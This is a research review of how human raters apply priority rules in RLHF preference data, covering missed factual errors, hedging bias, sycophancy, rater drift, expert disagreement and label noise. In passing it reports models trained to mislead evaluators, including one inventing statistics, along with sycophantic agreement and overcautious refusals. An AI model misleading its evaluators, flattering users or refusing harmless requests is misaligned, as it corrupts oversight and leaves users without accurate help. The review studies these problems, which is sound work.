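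These percentages are rough. The researchers checked about 60 answers in each style, so each of their rates is based on 6 to 14 errors, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two groups is large for both ordinary and assertive answers. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of just over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

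Suppose a rater told to put truthfulness first is as good at finding mistakes as these crowdworkers. When the more helpful answer is assertive and contains a mistake, the rater would notice the mistake about one time in eleven. The rest of the time, the rater would choose the false answer while trying to follow the rule. Missed mistakes in the less helpful answer would rarely change the choice, because the rater would usually choose the more helpful answer anyway.

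### Confidence and hedging

More assertive answers also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that people may perceive a good answer as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores.

Raters may dislike doubt more than they like confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in answers that human raters had chosen or rejected. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected answers, but the raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. If raters do react this way, a plain statement should do better than either "this is definitely true" or "this may be true".

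A rater who penalizes hedging breaks a truthfulness-first rule only if the doubt is justified. If nobody knows exactly when a village church was built, "probably in the twelfth century" is more truthful than "in 1143". The exact date looks more useful, but a rater who prefers it breaks the rule. If the date is well documented, "probably" adds nothing, and the rater is right to mark it down. Counting hedging words can't distinguish these cases.

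*One Bias After Another* (2026) drew part of this distinction for reward models. All the reward models it tested preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers stated with uncertainty. They were also an average of 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer contained uncertainty. Reward models can learn such biases from raters or develop them in other ways, so these results are weaker evidence about raters than the counts of human judges' choices.

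### Agreeing with the user

An answer that agrees with the user can look helpful even when the user is wrong. Researchers call the habit of telling users what they want to hear *sycophancy*.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer sycophantic answers, using 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features, and it was right on 71.3% of new pairs. No single feature changed the chance of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful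 answers.

The same researchers ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, one answer explained why it was wrong, and another agreed with it persuasively. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to select one. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

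This looks more like a failure to recognize falsehoods than a taste for flattery. The crowdworkers were judging answers to other people's mistaken beliefs, so an answer that agreed with those beliefs did not flatter the crowdworkers. If they had preferred agreement for its own sake, it is not obvious why the difficulty of the misconception would have mattered.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger analysis that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. A language model scored how far each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The analysis covers three datasets: Anthropic's data; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two models' answers; and Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves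 out ties.

| Dataset | Chosen answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer chosen when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

People in the first two datasets modestly preferred agreeable answers, but this preference almost disappeared in Community Alignment. Much of it is harmless or even correct. For instance, when the user had made a valid factual claim, people in Anthropic's data chose the more agreeable answer 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one.

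Results differ across datasets in the cases that matter for a truthfulness-first rule, where the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the same gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, while raters in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain part of the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they like, often about their own problem, while paid raters in a study of values may think harder about whether the user deserves support.

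If the instructions have this much influence, a lean toward agreement is not a fixed trait of human raters, and a clear rule might reduce it. These datasets can't show how much, because none of their raters had a rule that put truthfulness above pleasing the user.

### Answers trained to convince

Raters judge answers from models that developers are training to earn high ratings. That training could make the models' mistakes harder to spot, and raters would then make more errors even if they worked just as carefully.

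*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared models before and after training on a stand-in for human approval. The models either answered a question about a long passage and argued for their answer, or wrote a computer program. For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork had three minutes to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words) and decide which of two answers was correct. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Raters were paid more for correct judgements.

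The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

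The trained models were barely more accurate than before training, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. This doesn't seem to be because evaluators put in less effort, since the students on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In one reading example, the trained model invented statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

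Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused the increase. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they report that the training code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to identify the right answer. The reward model did not receive the story. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. After they supplied the full stories and made some other changes, accuracy rose during training along with the reward.

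Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators. Even so, their rerun makes the increase from training a poor guide to what ordinary training would produce.

The figures from before training are harder to dismiss, because they depend on what the human evaluators noticed, and the evaluators had the passage. They accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers on the reading task, even though they only had to judge whether answers were correct and earned a bonus for getting it right. A rater who also has to judge helpfulness and apply a priority rule has more to do, but usually sees two answers side by side. If the answers contradict each other on a fact, the rater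 knows what to check.

### Stretching the exceptions

OpenAI's evaluation rule made an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only "slightly" less truthful. A rater who likes such an answer might be generous about what counts as "slightly". No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, but Hosking and colleagues found a rating habit that could cause it.

The researchers mixed in answers that the same model had written to different requests. These answers were off topic, but their facts should have been as accurate as those in the other answers, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts separately from relevance. The crowdworkers still marked the off-topic answers as containing more factual errors. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgements. The same habit could make the mistakes in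 a very helpful answer look smaller than they are.

A small change of this kind could make the exception seem to apply much more often. Suppose the more helpful answer is less truthful by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points on a seven-point scale, each equally often, and the company means 1 point by "slightly". The condition should then hold for 20% of the pairs. If a good impression hides one point of the gap, a 2-point gap also looks slight, and the condition seems to hold for 40%.

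The exception is not supposed to apply when stakes are high, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no consistent pattern of people becoming stricter when more depends on the answer. In Anthropic's data, the lean toward agreeable answers fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3. Anthropic's raters were crowdworkers playing the part of a user, while the Arena's voters were real users, who may have wanted reassurance most when the matter was serious.

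### When raters are too cautious

Raters can also break a priority rule by favouring caution. If a cat owner asks which houseplants are poisonous, a rater might choose a refusal over a good list of plants because refusing feels safer. But the two responses are equally harmless, so the rater should choose the list even under a strict harmlessness-first order.

OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT's raters had applied the instruction to reward humility too strongly and come to favour hedging. But they guessed this from the finished model's behaviour, and OpenAI published no count of how often raters chose a hedged answer over a better, more direct one.

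In some of the examples that Buyl and colleagues print from Anthropic's harmlessness data, the rater's choice looks overcautious. One user asked how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The rater rejected a reply that asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend, and chose one that steered the conversation toward the good that belief in God might do. In another example, the user asked about Donald Trump, and the rater chose a reply that complained the question was too broad over one that answered it directly. The direct answer, that the Justice Department was suing the president for inciting riots, may have been false, in which case a truthfulness-first rule would also favour the evasive reply. Buyl and colleagues chose these examples because language models disagreed about them, so the examples don't show how common excess caution is.

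An overcautious model doesn't prove that its raters were overcautious either. Meta trained Llama 2 on human preferences, and when Hosking and colleagues asked it how to make sloe gin, its answer included warnings that this could be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. But the researchers had also given it a standing instruction to be safe and avoid dangerous content, which could have caused the warnings.

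Most studies of refusals find that people dislike them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals consistently caused the most negative reactions and partial answers the least negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users tended to praise models for not refusing inappropriate requests, including attempts to get around a model's safety training. The people in these studies were users with no guidelines to follow, so raters told to put harmlessness first might well react differently.

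Raters' choices don't always show such a strong dislike of refusals. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that refusals did little to distinguish chosen from rejected answers in its preference data. Raters who feel strongly about refusals could still produce that result if the dataset mixes harmless and dangerous requests, because they would reject refusals of harmless requests and choose refusals of dangerous ones.

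Which way raters lean therefore seems to depend heavily on what the project asks of them. People who judge as users tend to mark down refusals and sometimes reward agreement, while raters asked about harm can favour evasive replies. Missed factual errors, however, benefit the answer that looks more helpful, whatever the rater values. Reviewers can also spot a needless refusal afterwards much more easily than a confident falsehood.

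### Does a lean grow over weeks of work?

Raters may change as they work because they get tired, forget parts of the guidelines or develop shortcuts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort preference labels, and proposes a framework for auditing them. The available measurements of such changes come from other kinds of labelling, and none compares helpfulness with another quality.

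*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and all three tended to give longer runs of the same label as the work went on. These changes do not necessarily indicate carelessness, because labels on which everyone agreed took about as long as labels on which everyone disagreed. The researchers concluded that speed and quality changed independently.

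Accuracy can also fall within a single session. Among people who had labelled small photographs, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identified 18 whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. These 18 are not typical, because the researchers were looking for such people to simulate unreliable experts. Average accuracy across all the labellers was 94.9%. The accuracy of one labeller the researchers examined closely changed unevenly. It rose at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then fell and partly recovered.

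*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, shows how to test for drift properly. Two people labelled passages from research papers, and also marked whether they found them annoying. The passages came in random order, so a change over time could not simply reflect harder material later on. Each person also saw 80 passages twice without being told. One gave the same label both times to 61 of them, and the other to 67.

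The second person labelled two batches on different days, and called 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Within each batch the rate was flat. If a similar jump occurred in a project with a priority rule, a weekly chart of violations might seem to show a gradual increase even if the raters had changed their standard only once, perhaps after a break or a conversation about the guidelines.

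Raters could also improve with experience. The BeaverTails crowdworkers seemed to improve over two months, though a change of procedure may explain part of that. Raters may learn which kinds of answer tend to contain invented facts, and so become less likely to choose a false answer because it looks helpful.

Even a reliable rise in violations would not prove that the raters had changed. Companies often collect labels in rounds and retrain the model between them, so raters in the tenth week may be judging more fluent and confident answers than they saw in the first. If mistakes in those answers are harder to spot, raters with the same standards and care will choose more false ones. A project would have to show raters some of the first week's conflict pairs again in the tenth week, without telling them, to separate the two explanations.

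## Do experts apply the rules more consistently than crowdworkers?

Crowdworkers miss many factual errors, so an obvious remedy is to hire experts. "Expert" can mean a subject specialist or one of the company researchers who wrote the guideline. A specialist such as a pharmacist can tell that an answer about blood pressure tablets is wrong and what might happen to somebody who followed it, but may not know how the company wants to trade safety against helpfulness. The researchers know what they wanted the rule to do, including whether leaving out a warning makes an answer only "slightly" less harmless, but they may not know the right dose.

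Raters who agree with the pharmacist have probably got the facts right, while those who agree with the researchers have probably understood the rule. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the person who wrote a criterion for judging medical answers and two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 items. The criterion's author and one clinician gave the same label to 47 (kappa 0.88), but kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47. One clinician evidently read the criterion much as its author did, but medical training alone did not lead the other to the same reading.

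### Agreement with the people who set the task

Early attempts to train language models on human preferences had problems because researchers and raters wanted different things. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers and their hired raters picked the same summary of an online post only 38% of the time. They were choosing among several summaries, so this figure isn't comparable with agreement rates for choices between two.

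Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to close the gap. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with them. They also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

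The instructions also gave raters a loose priority order. They listed six qualities of a good summary (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style) and gave more weight to those near the top. But they set no firm rules for trading one quality against another. Raters were to learn how to make these tradeoffs "through practice and feedback". Because part of the rule was unwritten and known only to the researchers, agreement with them was the natural test of whether raters had learned it.

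On the comparisons that researchers had labelled most often, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4). These margins are single standard errors, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

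The researchers found the hardest comparisons just as difficult, and agreed with one another on only about 65% of them. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. So even the people who write a guideline may not interpret it the same way until they talk through cases. Some of the raters' disagreement was random, since taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

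Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selecting crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their writing. It expected that people who had interesting conversations with the model would also judge it well. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data when Anthropic made its first selection. Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward honest answers, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links.

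Anthropic's researchers agreed with these crowdworkers on 63% of about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 68%. The researchers call the agreement poor, but they suspect the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model was trained on crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on thousands of choices can average out individual slips, so this suggests that some of the crowdworkers' disagreement with the researchers was random too.

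The difference between 77% and 63% is a poor measure of the raters' ability, partly because raters in one project compared short summaries and those in the other compared turns in open-ended conversations. Stiennon and colleagues also kept raters who agreed with them, and OpenAI later screened InstructGPT's raters in a similar way, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. Selecting raters for agreement raises the agreement rate but doesn't establish that the researchers' standard is right.

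### Three psychiatrists, one rubric

Subject specialists can disagree strongly even when they share a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented messages about mental health. Four language models had each answered 90 messages, which varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. They then scored each answer alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

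The table gives each psychiatrist's average score, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater and Krippendorff's alpha.

| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
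| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and every factor's ICC is well below that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The ICCs may be low partly because most answers did well on most factors. When answers differ little in quality, modest differences between raters make up most of the variation in scores.

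Alpha for boundaries was negative, which can happen when raters differ in strictness, even if they don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If two raters gave every answer a 4 and a third gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although nobody had ranked any answer above another. The real scores were similar to this pattern. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. If a company used these scores only to compare answers, Rater C's strictness would seldom reverse a comparison, but Rater C's scores would tie at 2 for about 85% of randomly chosen pairs.

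Jafari and colleagues emphasize that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes can be fatal. The average distance of a score from the three psychiatrists' mean was 0.598 points for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. It was marginally highest, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Better evidence for the claim is that seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm, although those topics made up only a fifth of all answers.

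### What the psychiatrists were looking for

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach.

- **Rater A put safety first.** The first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone. An answer that avoided active harm usually passed, even if it missed a chance to help more.
- **Rater B cared most about engagement.** An answer can be perfectly safe but so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. Rater B counted this as a serious failure.
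- **Rater C emphasized culture and context.** The same answer might suit one community and be wrong for another, and a chatbot can't know who is reading or what help they can get. Rater C therefore wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

Suppose a user says that everything feels pointless, and the chatbot replies with a correct crisis number, a suggestion to see a doctor and little else. Rater A might approve because the answer is safe and directs the user to help. Rater B might worry that its cold tone will alienate the user, and Rater C might object that it lacks a disclosure that it comes from an AI. A rule that puts harmlessness first wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Rater B thinks a cold tone can be harmful.

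Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies that better measurement can't reconcile. This is plausible for tone and engagement but less convincing for boundaries, where the raters disagreed most. The rubric reserved a 4 for answers that gave a "clear role statement" and recommended professional care when necessary. Rater C gave high marks only to answers that reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional, which is close to the rubric's wording. Rater A accepted answers that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, which is a looser reading.

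The rubric was also unclear. A score of 2 meant an answer both lacked a disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer that lacked a disclaimer but did not overstep did not clearly fit any level. Some of the conflict over boundaries may therefore be what Harvey and colleagues call ambiguity, and a more precise rubric could have reduced it.

The paper's main text treats Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that Rater C saw the most harm, but the printed rubric defines 5 as "no foreseeable harm". If the psychiatrists used the rubric as printed, Rater C considered the answers the least harmful and Rater B considered them the most harmful. Rater C, who was the strictest on boundaries, would then be the most lenient on harm, so a specialist who is strict on one criterion may be lenient on another.

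The psychiatrists sometimes didn't distinguish between factors. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so asking about them separately added little. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901, compared with 0.397 for Rater A's. Rater B may have scored both factors from a general impression, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to do.

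### How far three raters can take the argument

Jafari and colleagues rightly call their result an existence proof. Three qualified people who had practised with a shared rubric still disagreed badly, so qualifications and a rubric don't guarantee agreement. The study can't show how common such disagreement is among psychiatrists, let alone specialists in other fields, and all three raters had trained in the United States. The third rater also accounts for much of the largest gap, which was on boundaries, where Raters A and B differed by only 0.28 points on average.

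The study also doesn't compare experts with crowdworkers, who might have disagreed even more. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some apparent differences in philosophy could instead be individual raters' inconsistency. In one study of breast biopsies, for example, pathologists who re-examined slides with abnormal cells of an intermediate kind repeated their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

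The psychiatrists scored each factor separately and had no priority rule to apply. They disagreed about the judgements that such a rule depends on, including whether an answer is harmful and by how much. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, partly because long discussion might make the psychiatrists conform instead of giving independent professional opinions. This is a good objection if a company wants to learn what psychiatrists think, but not if it wants them to extend its own rule to new cases, the first of Coyne's three roles, because that role requires them to conform to the rule.

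### Narrower questions for clinicians

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement on the same sensitive subject. Six licensed clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk, with three clinicians per conversation. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82).

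The clinicians filled in a form with 30 fairly concrete items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when necessary. The items were grouped into five dimensions, and the most severe problem in each dimension determined its rating. If a clinician marked one item as having high potential for harm, good performance on other items in that dimension couldn't compensate. This is a small priority rule that the clinicians could apply without weighing items against each other.

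Factors other than the form could also explain the better agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the benchmark, and they received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The conversations also seem to have varied more in quality than the answers in the psychiatrists' study. Clinicians rated 24% of the dimensions as potentially very harmful and 31% as best practice. Bigger differences between items tend to raise alpha. Only a trial that gives the same clinicians both kinds of form could isolate the form's effect.

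Clinicians also had serious disagreements about concrete items. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 229 times out of 1,350. In 27.5% of these disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm".

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, provides a larger test of how physicians apply written criteria. Physicians read a model's answer and decided whether it met a particular criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

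The physicians therefore agreed 77.5% of the time, which is higher than many of the rates for crowdworkers. But 77% of all verdicts were that the answer met the criterion, so two physicians who guessed in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. The resulting kappa is a little under 0.4, which is better than chance but far from perfect, even for a yes-or-no question.

The physicians disagreed for different reasons from those in the psychiatrists' study. Consistent differences between physicians, such as in strictness, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation was specific to individual cases, so a physician who was lenient on one answer might be strict on the next.

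Physicians disagreed more often about how a chatbot should respond when the conversation lacked context, such as the patient's age or medication, or had ambiguous wording. In a subset of 8,526 cases, they disagreed on 28.0% of such conversations, compared with 13.2% of those without uncertainty and 13.4% of those where medicine had no settled answer. However, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

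Physicians disagree with each other enough that a model can match their verdicts better than the average physician does. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats figures from the HealthBench paper in which the average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians' verdicts and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, on a balanced accuracy scale from 0 to 1. As with Anthropic's reward model, this may be because the model applies a typical reading of the criteria more consistently than individual people do, so the higher score doesn't prove that it is a better doctor.

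### The same items, judged by both groups

The best way to test whether expertise improves consistency is to give experts and crowdworkers the same items. Researchers have done this several times, but apparently never with a priority rule and a set of conflict pairs.

In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of answers. The project had screened the experts for knowledge of the subject. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha's counts also imply that the two crowdworkers agreed with each other on 55% of the pairs where the experts agreed. People tend to agree on the same easy pairs, so the crowdworkers' agreement rate across all pairs was probably lower than 55%, and therefore close to the experts' 49.9%. The experts seem to have been little or no more consistent than the crowdworkers in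 their overall preferences.

Jha also looked at the 2,885 pairs on which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Rater error alone could explain this rate, even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things from an answer. If every rater, expert or not, independently picked the better answer 82% of the time and nobody called a tie, two unanimous groups would contradict each other about as often. Attributing the reversals to expertise would require comparing them with reversals between two groups of crowdworkers.

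The same paper reports that on 246 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test for chatbots, the benchmark's authors, who wrote the guidelines, and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. This is close to the rate between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, but the tasks differ.

Experts had a clearer advantage on narrower questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts and crowdworkers read the same 200 conversations, in which one person described a problem and another offered support, and answered 21 questions about the support. The three experts' median alpha was 0.55, and they were consistently more reliable than the crowdworkers.

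How well the experts agreed depended heavily on the question. Their median weighted kappa was 0.77 for whether the supporter gave practical advice and 0.69 for whether they encouraged the other person to say more, both of which a rater can point to in the text. It was only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of someone's feelings. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers doing short tasks tend not to read complicated guidelines, so part of the gap between the groups may exist because experts do read them.

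An expert can also apply much the same standard as crowdworkers but make fewer mistakes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German-speaking crowdworkers and one expert labelled TikTok material for hate speech. The average kappa was 0.47 between two crowdworkers and 0.65 between the expert and a crowdworker. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. If the expert had held a very different view of hate speech, the expert would probably have agreed with individual crowdworkers less than they agreed with each other.

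*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar weakness in crowdworkers who sorted texts using a codebook, a set of written definitions for each category. Crowdworkers agreed with the other human coders less than those coders agreed with one another. But even those coders agreed with one another less on the harder, less reliable tasks.

### Facts, rules and risks

Whether to hire a specialist depends on which part of the judgement is difficult. For checking facts, specialists should help most when errors are hard to see. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a dietitian and two nutritionists scored the same 50 answers to clinical nutrition questions. They had a reference answer and the patient's details, and agreed reasonably well on factual accuracy and completeness. Crowdworkers without such knowledge or material would have to look up each claim.

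Knowing the subject may matter less than knowing the rule when raters apply a written guideline. Suppose a guideline puts truthfulness first and the more helpful of two answers contains an error. To follow the guideline, a rater has to notice the error and then choose the other answer because of it. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Rater | Notices the error | Follows the rule after noticing | Follows the rule overall |
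|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, subtle error | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Trained crowdworker, subtle error | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| Specialist, obvious error | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Trained crowdworker, obvious error | 95% | 95% | 90% |

Specialists do far better than trained crowdworkers when the error is subtle, but trained crowdworkers do better when the error is obvious. A specialist who thinks a small error doesn't matter may deliberately overrule the guideline, and would do the same if asked again.

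Specialist knowledge is least likely to produce agreement on **weighing risks**. The nutrition experts did not agree on safety, although they rated it on the same form as accuracy. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user but 0.40 for how much it endorsed what the user had said, and the second figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small. In DICES, safety experts often rated conversations unsafe that most crowdworkers accepted, but this shows only that the two groups' thresholds differed.

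Hiring a single specialist would hide this disagreement. If a company had used only Rater A or only Rater C to judge boundaries, its labels would have looked consistent, but most of the answers that earned a 4 from one rater would have earned a 2 from the other.

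## How much of the priority violation in reward models comes from the labels?

A reward model violates a priority rule when it gives the higher score to the answer that should lose, either because it learned from raters' mistakes or because it makes mistakes of its own. Nobody seems to have measured what share of these violations comes from the labels. Experiments that deliberately change labels show that the share could be large. But reward models also get pairs wrong that their raters got right, and some violations require both an imperfect label and a reward model that overgeneralizes from it.

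### Four sources

Suppose a company wants harmlessness to come first, but its reward model scores the week-long fast above the smaller portions and regular walks. There are four possible reasons.

- **Different instructions.** The raters followed a rule that put something else first, as InstructGPT's did in training, or they had no rule at all.
- **Systematic rater error.** The raters had the right rule but usually broke it on pairs like this one, perhaps because they didn't know that long fasts are dangerous.
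- **Random rater error.** The raters usually chose correctly on such pairs but sometimes slipped.
- **The reward model's own failure.** The labels were right, but the reward model didn't learn the pattern or didn't apply it to a new kind of prompt.

Collecting more labels from the same raters reduces the effect of random error and may help the reward model generalize, but it does not correct wrong instructions or systematic error.

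Mistakes can also enter the labels after the raters have finished. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with ratings from a language model. Correcting the bug changed the chosen answer in nearly half of the examples. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

It is easy to assume the wrong rating instructions for a public dataset, because "chosen" means different things in different datasets. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers in two datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer answer in each pair. In Anthropic's data, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because "rejected" often meant less helpful.

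These figures don't measure priority violations. A rater who picks the less harmful of two unsafe answers has followed a harmlessness-first rule, so the paper's description of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted" is too strong. A pair of safe answers involves no conflict over safety. But a developer who treats Anthropic's helpfulness labels as safety labels will train a reward model on the wrong priority, however careful the raters were.

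Mixing datasets can teach a reward model opposite priorities. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to find features that distinguish the two answers in a pair, then estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In Chatbot Arena, refusing the request lowered that chance by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Neither group of raters broke a rule by choosing this way, but a reward model trained on both datasets gets contradictory signals about when to refuse.

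### What random error does to the scores

Let P be the probability that a rater prefers answer A when nobody slips. Now flip a fraction e of the labels at random, whatever the answers say. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The new probability is

P′ = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½). As long as e is below ½, P′ is on the same side of ½ as P, so the better answer still gets the higher score. If e equals ½, the labels are random, and if e is above ½, the order reverses.

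The score gap does change. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the basis of most reward modelling. Under this model, the gap between two scores is ln(P / (1 − P)). The table shows how much of the gap remains.

| Score gap without errors | 10% of labels flipped | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
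| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 |

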